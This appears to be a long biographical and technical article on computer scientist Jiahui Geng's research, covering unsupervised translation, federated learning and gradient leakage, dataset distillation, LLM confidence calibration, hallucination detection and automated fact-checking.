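# Jiahui Geng: career and research on the trustworthiness of large language models

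## Education and doctoral research: from machine translation to data privacy, 2015 to 2023

Jiahui Geng is a computer scientist who works on the safety and trustworthiness of large language models. He is a tenure-track assistant professor at Linköping University in Sweden, where he moved from a postdoctoral post at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He first studied automation, then machine translation, and did his doctorate on ways to analyse hospital data without moving it out of the hospital.

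A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which lets it generate text. Each layer of the network represents each token as a vector of numbers called a hidden state. A hallucination is output that is false or unsupported but reads as a statement of fact. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input.

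### Translating without parallel text

Geng received a bachelor's degree in automation from Southeast University in China in 2015 and a master's in computer science from RWTH Aachen University in Germany in 2018. He wrote on his homepage during his doctoral years that his master's focused on machine translation and that Hermann Ney, of Aachen's language technology group, supervised it.

Geng co-wrote a paper from that group, *Improving Unsupervised Word-by-Word Translation with Language Model and Denoising Autoencoder* (Kim, Geng and Ney, 2019). Neural translation systems of the time needed huge collections of sentences paired with their translations, and few language pairs had them. The paper describes a translator built from separate text in each language, with no paired sentences.

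They began with word embeddings, vectors that place words with similar uses near one another. They learned each language's embeddings separately, then looked for a linear map that aligns one language's vectors with the other's. They trained a second network to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones, and adjusted the map to make that network misclassify them. They then refitted the map ten times, using pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a makeshift dictionary. The system translates a word by finding the nearest vector in the other language.

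That lookup ignores context, and the nearest word is often a synonym or a wrong inflection. So Kim and colleagues added a language model. For a source word $f$, a candidate translation $e$ and the words $h$ already chosen, the score is

$$\text{score}(e) = a \log s(e,f) + b \log P(e \mid h)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of the two embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1, $P$ is the probability of $e$ after $h$, and the weights $a$ and $b$ were 1 and 0.1 in the experiments. The language model was much simpler than an LLM and was based on counts of sequences of up to five words.

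The output still has one word for every source word, in the source language's order. For example, the German "Ich höre zu" becomes "I'm listening to", with an unneeded "to" at the end. To fix these errors, the team trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that restores clean sentences from damaged ones. They made the training data by taking clean sentences, shuffling words over short distances, dropping some words and inserting common ones at random. At translation time, they gave the network the word-by-word output as the damaged sentence.

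The table gives the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| System | German–English | English–German | French–English | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 11.1 | 6.7 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| With language model | 14.5 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| With denoising as well | 17.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Best earlier system compared | 13.3 | 9.6 | 15.6 | 15.1 |

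The abstract reports better results than the state of the art, which is true for three of the four translation directions. Older systems scored higher on English to French. Correcting word order helped less than handling deleted and inserted words. On German–English, training on shuffled sentences alone raised the score from 14.5 to 14.9, adding deletions raised it to 15.7, and adding insertion noise, which the team devised, raised it to 17.2. These scores are now outdated, but the method's main attraction was that it needed only one or two days of training on a single graphics processor.

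### The doctorate and the CLARIFY network

Geng moved to the University of Stavanger in Norway for his doctorate under Chunming Rong. He held a post in CLARIFY, a doctoral training network that the European Union funded through its Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions. CLARIFY aimed to develop a platform for digital pathology, in which pathologists examine scanned biopsy slides on a screen. It focused on three conditions that are hard to diagnose: triple-negative breast cancer, high-risk non-muscle-invasive bladder cancer and spitzoid melanocytic lesions of the skin. Geng worked on security and privacy. The university and the Norwegian company bitYoga trained him jointly.

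The network also sent its students abroad. Geng spent three months at the University of Amsterdam working on blockchain with Zhiming Zhao's group, a stay he describes in CLARIFY's *When blockchain meets cloud computing* (2021). In June and July 2022 he was at the University of Granada with Rafael Molina. In *Gaussian process is the future direction of personalized federated learning*, Geng explains that the problem there was how to train a shared model when one hospital's images are labelled only for whether cancer is present and another's are graded by severity. The group planned to use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. None of the twelve publications that Geng lists in his thesis has a Granada co-author. His third stay was at the Technical University of Munich, and researchers from Munich and Amsterdam co-authored his survey of dataset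 distillation.

Geng's thesis, *Taking Computation to Data*, was published in September 2023. It starts from the premise that when data is too sensitive to move, the analysis should be done where the data is held. From this he derives two design principles. Outsiders must pass strict access control before using internal data, and raw data must be processed to protect privacy before anything derived from it leaves. The output can be a small synthetic dataset or a locally trained model used in place of the data.

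Geng is first author of three of the five papers in the thesis: one on attacks against federated learning, the distillation survey, and one on a workflow platform. Rong is first author of a fourth, a position paper on open computing infrastructure. For the fifth, on access control, the thesis's list of papers names Geng first, but the university's record of the thesis names Hanif Tadjik first.

### Federated learning between hospitals

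In federated learning, several sites train a shared model by exchanging model updates while keeping their raw data on site. In a round between hospitals, a central server sends the current model to each participating hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own slides for several passes, masks the update by encryption or secret sharing, and returns it. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it out for the next round. Training stops when the error is low enough or the set number of rounds is complete.

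The usual way to combine is a weighted average in which hospital $k$ counts in proportion to its number of images, $\lambda_k = |D_k| / \sum_i |D_i|$. This rewards size, and a large hospital with an unusual mix of patients can drag the shared model off course. Geng was second author to Yongli Mou of RWTH Aachen on a remedy. The server keeps a small test set with equal numbers from every class, scores each hospital's model on it, and shifts the weights toward the better scorers:

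$$\lambda_k = \gamma \tilde{s}_k + (1-\gamma)\frac{|D_k|}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

where $\tilde{s}_k$ is the hospital's share of the total score and $\gamma$ sets how much the score matters. They tried it on standard image collections and on ISIC-2019, a public set of more than 25,000 pictures of skin lesions, which they divided unevenly among four simulated clients. A second paper with Mou goes the other way and lets each site keep its own final classifier, so that only the feature-extracting part of the model has to suit everyone.

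### What shared gradients give away

Keeping the images in the hospital does not make them private, because the update the hospital sends out depends on them. In the simplest version of federated learning, this update is a gradient, which has one number for each weight in the model and gives the change that would reduce the error on the training images. In *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021) worked out how much an attacker can recover from the gradient.

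The attacker knows the model and one participant's gradient. He starts from an image of random noise, computes the gradient that this image would produce, and adjusts the pixels to shrink the gap between the two gradients. As the gap closes, the noise turns into something like the private image. Earlier researchers had shown this much. The weak spot was the labels. For a single image the gradient at output $n$ is $p_n - y_n$, the predicted probability minus 1 for the true class or minus 0 for any other, so the one negative value gives the label away. In a batch these values blend, and the best earlier attack, GradInversion, could recover each label only once. Geng and colleagues estimate how many images of each class the batch holds:

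$$N_c \approx P_c - \frac{B\,G_c}{A}$$

$N_c$ is the number of images of class $c$, $P_c$ is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to that class over the batch, and $B$ is the batch size. $G_c$ is the summed gradient of the last layer for the class, and $A$ is the average total input to that layer. The attacker estimates the unknown $P_c$ and $A$ by feeding made-up data through the network.

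On batches of sixteen ImageNet photographs with six extra copies of one label, GradInversion identified 62.3% of the labels correctly, and the new method identified 99.2%. Wrong labels also degrade the reconstructed images. With one duplicate in the batch, GradInversion's reconstructions fell to a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.6 decibels (higher is closer to the original), compared with 19.1 for the new method. When all sixteen labels differed, the two attacks scored almost the same, 19.96 and 20.03, and the new one did better only when the attacker had collected several updates on the same images. The improvement is therefore mostly in recovering labels, which is useful in practice because real batches contain duplicates. The attack also works when sites share trained weights instead of gradients, because the attacker can divide the total change in the weights by the number of steps and treat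 the result as a gradient.

The experiments leave the risk to hospitals uncertain because they used LeNet, a small network, and everyday photographs, which are very different from biopsy slides. They also assume that the attacker sees one participant's unmasked update. Secure aggregation would prevent this by masking each update so that the server sees only the combined result, though Geng notes in the thesis that operators may switch it off to trace participants who send poor updates.

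The standard defences have drawbacks. Differential privacy adds noise to limit the effect of any single record, which makes the model less accurate, and encryption slows everything down. In the 2023 journal version, Geng and his co-authors use their experiments to propose two less burdensome measures, which are to train for more passes before sharing and to compose batches so that some classes appear several times. The 2021 figures support the second measure. Reconstructed images with the same label blend together, and the signal-to-noise ratio dropped to 13.6 when every label occurred twice and to 12.2 when it occurred four times. The case for longer local training is weaker, since the earlier paper includes reconstructions after as many as sixteen passes. Neither measure provides the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy.

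### Dataset distillation

If the hospital would rather share data than a model, it can try dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. A model trained on the synthetic set should ideally make about as many errors on real data as one trained on the original. An optimiser creates the synthetic images pixel by pixel rather than selecting them from the original set. *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) organises the methods of the time, which Geng divides into two families in the thesis. Meta-learning methods train a model on the synthetic set, measure its error on the real data and adjust the images to reduce that error, which takes a lot of computation. The other methods use a substitute goal that takes less computation, such as matching the gradients or statistics that real images produce.

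Chen, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation*, tested some researchers' conclusion that distilled images, which are often unrecognisable, protect privacy. They used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given image was in the original training set, and scored it by AUC, on which 50% is pure guessing and 100% is perfect. From CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they distilled ten images per class, varying the number of originals. The attack on a distillation method called IDC reached 98.07% with 40 originals per class and 56.34% with 400.

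The first figure overstates the weakness of distillation, because IDC packs four shrunken pictures into each synthetic image, so ten images have room for all forty originals. The two other methods tested came out at about 76% and 78% under the same conditions, and close to 53% with 400 originals. The compression therefore protects the patients, but it also reduces accuracy. A small network trained on the whole of CIFAR-10 classified 89.6% of test images correctly, compared with 65.1% for the best method using ten distilled images per class. Chen and colleagues also found that the classes the original model already handled badly tended to lose the most accuracy, which is undesirable in a diagnostic tool.

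The field has since moved toward generative models. *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (2026), a paper on the technique, attributes further progress to diffusion models, which many image generators use, and lists trustworthy distillation among the newer lines of work.

### Identity and access

The thesis's other principle concerns who is allowed access. *DID-eFed* (Geng, Kanwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a service through which outside researchers could run federated learning on hospital data, with a blockchain to control access. A blockchain is a shared record in which each block contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.

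A researcher first registers a decentralized identifier, an account name that no central authority owns. An issuer, such as the hospital consortium, checks that the researcher is a member or a paying user and signs a digital claim confirming this. The researcher keeps the claim in a private wallet and presents it when asking for access. The service looks up the identifiers' public keys and verifies the signatures. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, then applies the access rules. The researcher's personal details stay in the wallet and are not stored on the blockchain.

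This access control is important because an admitted user in *DID-eFed* can not only choose the model and training settings but also view the size and distribution of each site's data, and even some of the samples. That is a lot of access to medical images, and it is in tension with the promise that data stays private.

Geng and his colleagues then built prototypes. The access-control paper combines identifiers with smart contracts that hold each organisation's rules, and measures how the blockchain's settings affect its speed. The workflow platform lets organisations contribute data and programs to a joint computation. The thesis demonstrates it on a small task, counting words in text files registered to two organisations. The files are kept on Microsoft's cloud storage, with only their digital fingerprints on the blockchain. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it is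 much less demanding than a hospital's workload. For future work, Geng suggests connecting systems like OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to such shared infrastructure, where they could answer users' questions and analyse data.

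## The survey of confidence and calibration in language models, 2023 to 2024

### The post in Abu Dhabi

Geng next worked at MBZUAI, where he moved from research on data privacy to research on the reliability of language models. His Linköping University staff page, *Jiahui Geng*, lists Fakhri Karray, Iryna Gurevych and Preslav Nakov as the people he worked with there. His published biographies give no start or end date for the post, but he was there by November 2023, two months after the date on his thesis, when the first version of his survey listed MBZUAI as his affiliation.

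He may have arrived earlier. The Technical University of Darmstadt advertised a post under Gurevych, *Postdoctoral Research Fellow at MBZUAI, UAE*, with an application deadline of 5 February 2023. The first contract was for a year and a half, and the holder would also belong to the UKP Lab, Gurevych's group at Darmstadt. An undated UKP Lab staff list describes Geng as an associated postdoctoral researcher, with a Stavanger email address and a master's as his highest degree, which suggests that he joined before he had his doctorate. The advertisement does not name him, so it is only a guess that this was his post.

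Gurevych was the link between the two places. Academia Europaea's *Iryna Gurevych* lists her as a full professor in Darmstadt and an adjunct professor at MBZUAI. On the survey, Geng, the first author, Gurevych, Nakov and Yuxia Wang listed MBZUAI addresses, while Fengyu Cai and Heinz Koeppl listed Darmstadt ones.

An LLM writes false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone. Confidence estimation gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be correct. With a good score, a system can withhold a doubtful answer, look up a source before it continues, or flag a likely hallucination. By 2023 many groups were working on such scores, but Geng, Wang and colleagues wrote in *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration* (2023) that they knew of no comprehensive review of the techniques. Much of that first version covers older models that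 choose from a fixed list of labels. The final version, *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2024), concentrates on LLMs and adds a section on applications. The team presented it as a poster at NAACL, a major conference on language technology, in Mexico City on 17 June 2024.

### What a good score has to do

Geng and colleagues distinguish two standards for a confidence score. Relative confidence only has to put answers in the right order, with likelier answers above less likely ones. For any two questions $x_i$ and $x_j$, with correct answers $y$ and model answers $\hat{y}$,

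$$\text{conf}(x_i,\hat{y}_i) \le \text{conf}(x_j,\hat{y}_j) \iff P(\hat{y}_i = y_i \mid x_i) \le P(\hat{y}_j = y_j \mid x_j)$$

Absolute confidence has to be right as a number. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.7, 70% should be correct:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{conf}(x,\hat{y}) = q) = q$$

This match between confidence and accuracy is calibration. The usual measure of how far a model misses it is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight each gap by the size of the group:

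$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, an accuracy of 0.75. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.6| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11$$

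The model is overconfident in the larger group and slightly underconfident in the smaller one. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling. The result can also depend on where the boundaries between groups fall.

These scores are also poor at ranking answers. The common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.71, its overall accuracy, ECE would fall to zero, but the scores could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a confidence score is useful.

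A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers also plot accuracy against confidence in a reliability diagram. With confidence on the horizontal axis, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, though the 2023 preprint mistakenly states the opposite.

### Why free text is harder than labels

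A classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative produces a probability for each label, and the higher one can serve as a confidence score, though it is often inflated. An LLM writing a sentence chooses from its whole vocabulary at every step, so the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, and nobody can compute the probability of them all.

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "She died in 1903" and "Her death came in 1903", and it gives each wording its own probability. Any one wording can therefore have a low probability even when the answer's total probability across all wordings is high. The amount of text that needs a confidence score also depends on the user. A translator may want to know which word is doubtful, while someone asking a question wants one score for the whole reply.

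Changing a prompt's template, examples or their order can also change a model's output and its accuracy. Scoring code differs between evaluations too. The original code for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that many developers use, compares the probabilities of the four option letters. HELM, a later evaluation suite, considers the entire vocabulary, and the evaluation harness from the research group EleutherAI uses the probability of the full answer text, adjusted for length. Geng and colleagues warn that such small differences have a large effect on how models rank.

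### White-box methods

White-box methods read a model's probabilities or hidden states, so they work only for someone who has access to them. The simplest multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)$$

Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer sentences. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Taking the $T$-th root of the product corrects for this and gives 0.9 in both cases. But an average can hide an important error, such as a low-probability year in a sentence of otherwise high-probability words. Some researchers therefore remove each token in turn, measure how much the meaning of the sentence changes, and give more weight to the tokens whose removal changes it most.

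Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with the problem of many wordings. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. A second model checks which answers imply each other, and those that do form a cluster with one meaning. The probabilities within each cluster $c$ are added together, and the score is the entropy over clusters:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

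Entropy over meanings is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. Suppose the model gives ten differently worded answers, eight with one meaning and two with another. If each answer counts equally, the entropy over wordings is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, while the entropy over meanings is only 0.50. Geng and colleagues reported that methods combining probabilities with meaning were the best at the time for open-ended questions. These methods require the model to answer each question several times.

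A probe takes less compute to run. Researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, pass them through the model and save the hidden states. They then train a small classifier to predict from a hidden state whether the statement is true. In a variant called P(IK), for "I know", they have the model answer each question several times, mark the answers, and train the classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model will get it right. Unlike the other white-box methods here, probes need labelled training data. Geng later worked on detectors of this kind.

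P(True) estimates a model's confidence by having it evaluate its own answer. The user gives the model the question and the answer it has just produced, asks whether the answer is true or false, and measures the probability of the word "True". The method needs one extra step and no training, but it depends on the model's ability to recognise its own mistakes.

### Black-box methods

Companies that sell access to their models often withhold token probabilities and hidden states. Black-box methods work without them, using only the model's output. The most obvious is to prompt the model to state its confidence with its answer, as a number or a word such as "low" or "high". In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues showed with OpenAI's GPT-3 that fine-tuning can teach a model to do this better. Geng and colleagues note, however, that a model's stated confidence often differs from its token probabilities,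 so it cannot simply replace them.

Consistency methods assume that a model's answers vary when it is uncertain. SelfCheckGPT, a hallucination detector from 2023, samples several more responses to the same prompt and compares the original response with them. If the original gives a person's birthplace as Leeds and the samples give Bristol, York and Leeds, the birthplace is suspect. The comparison can use simple word overlap, a model trained to spot contradictions, or another LLM. Like semantic entropy, the method needs many generations, and it fails when the model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

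A surrogate model is an open model that stands in for a closed one. The user feeds it the closed model's answer and uses the probability it assigns to that answer as the confidence score. This works to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. In 2023, Vaishnavi Shrivastava and colleagues combined surrogate probabilities with the closed model's own stated confidence, and the survey describes such combinations as a promising direction.

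### Correcting the scores

Calibration methods try to correct a model's confidence scores. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a number $T$ before they become probabilities. Researchers choose $T$ using a separate set of questions with known answers. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and so reduces overconfidence. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's top choice and accuracy do not change.

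Contextual calibration, which Tony Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, deals with a different fault. An LLM can classify text from a few examples in the prompt, but the examples may bias it toward one label. To measure the bias, the user keeps the examples $C$ and replaces the text to classify with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give every label the same probability. The correction divides by whatever it gives instead:

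$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid C, x)}{P(y \mid C, \text{N/A})}$$

For example, suppose the model gives "N/A" a 70% probability of being a positive review and a 30% probability of being a negative one. For a real review it gives 60% and 40%, so without correction the label would be positive. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative, so the label becomes negative. A later method replaces "N/A" with random text of average length and averages over several tries.

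This makes the labels more accurate but does not ensure that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The word "calibration" thus covers two aims in this literature. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the work on classification is mostly meant to remove bias and improve accuracy, but a reader who has just learned the definition of ECE could easily miss the change in meaning.

Some of the research on calibrating generated text comes from machine translation, Geng's first field. Aviral Kumar and Sunita Sarawagi found in 2019 that most translation systems were badly overconfident even when given the correct preceding words, and they proposed a temperature that varies from token to token. Sequence likelihood calibration works on whole sentences. The model generates several candidates, and further training raises the probability of those closest to a human-written reference, with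 a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### What the survey left open

The survey includes no new experiments, which it lists as a limitation. It explains how each method works, but readers can't tell from it which one to choose because the studies it collects used different models and tasks. It notes that a systematic benchmark for calibration methods was still missing and calls for one that covers many tasks and includes detailed annotation of long answers.

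In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) supply part of that comparison. They tested ten confidence methods on eleven LLMs, using 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. They also argue that a confidence score should stay the same when only the wording of the prompt (robustness) or the answer (stability) changes, and should change when the meaning of the answer does (sensitivity). The standard measures, they argue, overlook these properties.

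To show why this matters, they simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and compared four artificial ways of assigning confidence. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for the other metrics.

| Basis of the confidence score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is actually right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
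| Difficulty of the question only | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random 0 or 1, weighted by difficulty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| The same score for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The worrying result is in the second row, where a method that does not use the answer gets almost perfect calibration and a good AUROC but cannot help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. Semantic entropy has this limitation by design, since it produces one score per question.

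On real models, Xia and colleagues found that most methods were robust and stable but did poorly on sensitivity. This may partly be an artefact of the measure, which would penalise even a perfect method for giving the same low score to two wrong answers with different meanings. The simulation avoids this problem by assuming that all wrong answers to a question mean the same thing. The study leaves out consistency methods because its measures also depend on comparing several answers. It tests only factual question answering, so it does not provide the work on long answers that Geng and colleagues called for in the survey. The models tested include GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind current ones.

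The survey's classification has stayed more current than its list of models, many of which date from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Xia and colleagues cite it as one source for their own division of methods into five families. Four correspond closely to branches of the survey: token probabilities, stated confidence, hidden states and consistency. The fifth consists of separate models trained to predict whether the main model's answer is correct.

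In their survey, Geng and his co-authors observe that researchers often use "confidence" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, and they treat the two together. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) insist on separating them in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. One common distinction applies "uncertainty" to the spread of a model's possible answers to a question and "confidence" to one particular answer, which would make semantic entropy a measure of uncertainty. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field again in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*.

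The survey also raises the problem of human disagreement, which ECE handles badly. If 60% of people find each comment in a set offensive and 40% do not, a model that labels each one offensive with a confidence of 0.6 matches public opinion exactly. But if the majority label counts as correct, the model's accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 60%, so its ECE is 0.4, which is very poor. The measures from *Calibration Is Not Enough* work on ambiguous questions because they don't require a correct answer, but like ECE, they don't compare a model's confidence with the spread of human opinion.

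For VLMs, Geng and his colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knew whether the existing methods worked or whether the models were well calibrated. The 2024 version adds an early finding from Geng's own fact-checking research that the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4V had a much lower ECE than that of open models, which tended to be overconfident. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024), a study of stated confidence in LLMs and VLMs, found them overconfident most of the time. Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) tried uncertainty scores, consistency checks and trained classifiers on four VLMs, and found that such methods could detect hallucinations without outside tools.

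## Postdoctoral work on hallucination, fact-checking and safety, 2024 to 2025

### Hallucinations in vision-language models

The survey had left open whether confidence methods developed for text would also work on VLMs. In *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested detection methods that use only the VLM itself. Most earlier detectors relied on a separate model, such as an object detector, which adds computation and its own errors. Geng and Qing Li, a colleague at MBZUAI, share first authorship of the six-author paper.

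They compared token probabilities, consistency between repeated answers, and a probe, which they call supervised uncertainty quantification. The probe is the small classifier trained on hidden states that the survey describes. They tested four open models, MiniGPT-4 and three versions of LLaVA, on yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether an object appears in a picture, and on free-form picture descriptions. They added a larger LLaVA for the descriptions.

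The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the hardest set of object questions and on single sentences from one set of descriptions. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most false statements with few false alarms. Random guessing gets a score equal to the percentage of statements that are false.

| Method | Yes-or-no questions | Sentences in descriptions |
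|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.7 | 29.3 |
| Average token probability | 86.8 | 37.2 |
| Best consistency method | not tested | 44.1 |
| Probe | 92.4 | 61.2 |

The probe performed best on every model and dataset. Token probabilities, which need no training data, were almost as good on yes-or-no questions. But on descriptions they were little better than guessing, probably because the probability of a sentence also depends on its wording. Blurring the pictures made all three approaches worse.

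In most of these tests, the VLM processed text it had not written. Only one set of descriptions, hand-labelled by the team, came from a model under test, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The results therefore mainly show that hidden states help identify false text. They show less about how well a VLM's own mistakes can be caught as it makes them. *HALP* (2026) goes further in that direction with probes that use only the picture and question to predict, before a VLM generates any tokens, whether it will hallucinate. The probes reach an AUROC of up to 0.93 on newer models.

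Li and colleagues also found that the probe could not reliably tell "There is a red apple and a cute kitten" from the same sentence with "orange" in place of "apple". The probe uses the hidden state at the last token, which the changed word hardly affects.

### HD-NDEs

Li, Geng and six co-authors addressed this weakness for text-only models in *HD-NDEs* (Hallucination Detection-Neural Differential Equations), published in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Geng is the second and corresponding author.

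Suppose two answers to a question differ only in one word near the start. Their hidden states are the same up to that word, separate there, and move close together again over the shared ending. By the last token, there is almost no difference left for a classifier to use. The evidence is in the middle of the sequence, so the new detector uses the hidden states of all the tokens in order.

A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes, and solving it gives the whole path. In a neural differential equation, a neural network learns the rate of change from examples. The detector first runs a statement through the LLM and saves the last layer's hidden state for each token. It compresses each of these to 1,024 numbers (Llama-2-7B's have 4,096). A small network then computes a starting point $z(0)$ for a new path, and a second network, $f$, determines how the path continues:

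$$z(t) = z(0) + \int_0^t f(s, z(s))\,ds$$

In this basic version, the starting point fixes everything that follows, so the tokens can influence the path only through $z(0)$. A second version, the controlled differential equation, lets them steer it all the way along. It draws a smooth curve $Y$ through the compressed hidden states and integrates along that curve:

$$z(t) = z(0) + \int_0^t f(s, z(s))\,dY(s)$$

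In small steps, this is roughly

$$z_{t+1} \approx z_t + f(t, z_t)\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)$$

Each token changes $z$ by an amount that depends on the latest change in the hidden state and the current value of $z$. A wrong word early in the sentence can therefore put $z$ on a different path, and training can shape $f$ so that the paths stay apart after the hidden states have become similar again. A third version, the stochastic differential equation, adds random noise to the basic version and learns how much to use.

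The detector combines the points along the path into one vector, $z^*$. A final layer converts a weighted sum of the vector's entries into a probability that the statement is a hallucination. The team trained the networks on statements labelled true or false.

They used five datasets. For the first, they took true and false statements about companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions, and had GPT-4o write opposites that differ by as few words as possible, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The other four, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, HaluEval and NQ, are question-answering sets, from which they chose the right and wrong answers whose wording differed most. The six LLMs were Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

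These results are AUROC percentages for Vicuna-13B. SAPLMA is a last-token classifier, and MIND is a similar classifier trained on automatically labelled data.

| Method | Companies | Facts | Cities | Inventions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 52.4 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 54.7 | 54.0 |
| Average token probability | 60.2 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 55.3 | 55.1 |
| SAPLMA | 68.2 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 88.6 |
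| MIND | 69.8 | 70.7 | 65.8 | 71.2 | 88.9 |
| Basic equation | 72.9 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 80.4 | 83.8 |
| Controlled equation | 79.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 89.2 |
| Stochastic equation | 72.3 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 89.5 |

According to the abstract, the average gain across all six models was over 14% on the near-identical statements. On the question-answering sets, the older classifiers came within 6 points. This fits the explanation, since last-token classifiers do badly where the last tokens look alike. It also means the size of the gain depends on how the team built the data. Hallucinations in ordinary use are rarely either one word away from a true sentence or as different from one as possible, so the practical benefit probably lies between the two results.

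The detector also worked on a new subject. When the team trained its three versions on companies, facts and cities and tested them on inventions, each lost less than 2 points, while SAPLMA fell from 69.3 to 65.4.

The experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the differential equations, because they don't include a comparison with a recurrent network. This older design also processes a sequence step by step and could use every hidden state. Training takes about twice as long as it does for SAPLMA.

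### Fact-checking with evidence

Geng also worked on fact-checking, which compares a claim with outside evidence. A hidden-state detector, by contrast, gives readers a score without a reason to believe it. Much of the fact-checking work was group work under Preslav Nakov and Iryna Gurevych, and Geng's role varied.

Fact-checking systems usually split a long text into short claims and run a fixed number of web searches for each. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the number of searches depends on the LLM's confidence. Given a claim, the LLM answers "true" or "false" if it is confident, and otherwise writes a search query. The system adds the search results to the evidence and prompts the LLM again, until it answers or reaches a limit. Geng is the fourth of eight authors, and the paper cites his survey to support relying on the model's confidence.

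With GPT-4o-mini as the LLM, FIRE was about as accurate as rival systems, while its model fees were on average 7.6 times lower and its search fees 16.5 times lower. Two expensive rivals raised the model-fee average considerably. FIRE's model fees were about a third of those of SAFE, the most similar system. Checking 559 claims cost $0.14 in model fees and $0.20 in search fees with FIRE, compared with $0.43 and $2.93 with SAFE.

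The test data also favoured a system that saves money by not searching. When the team switched off searching, FIRE with GPT-4o did at least as well on two of the three datasets, so those claims were mostly common knowledge. The datasets also contained unclear claims, text that was not a claim, and wrong labels, which together caused 44 of the 135 errors that the team examined.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) includes a small test of a similar system on harder claims. Letting the model ask for a second search raised accuracy from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 general claims, but lowered it from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 claims about climate. When the researchers supplied the correct evidence, accuracy rose to 87.3% on the general claims and 70.9% on the climate claims, so finding the right evidence is a bigger problem than deciding when to search.

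Factcheck-Bench and OpenFactCheck were team projects. The ACL Anthology's author page, *Jiahui Geng*, lists him sixth of thirteen authors on Factcheck-Bench, a collection of LLM answers with human labels for each step of checking them. He is fifth of seven on both papers about OpenFactCheck, a toolkit for building fact-checkers and for evaluating both fact-checkers and LLMs on shared tests. According to MBZUAI's *Making LLM accuracy a matter of fact* (2025), Hasan Iqbal, then a master's student, led the development of OpenFactCheck.

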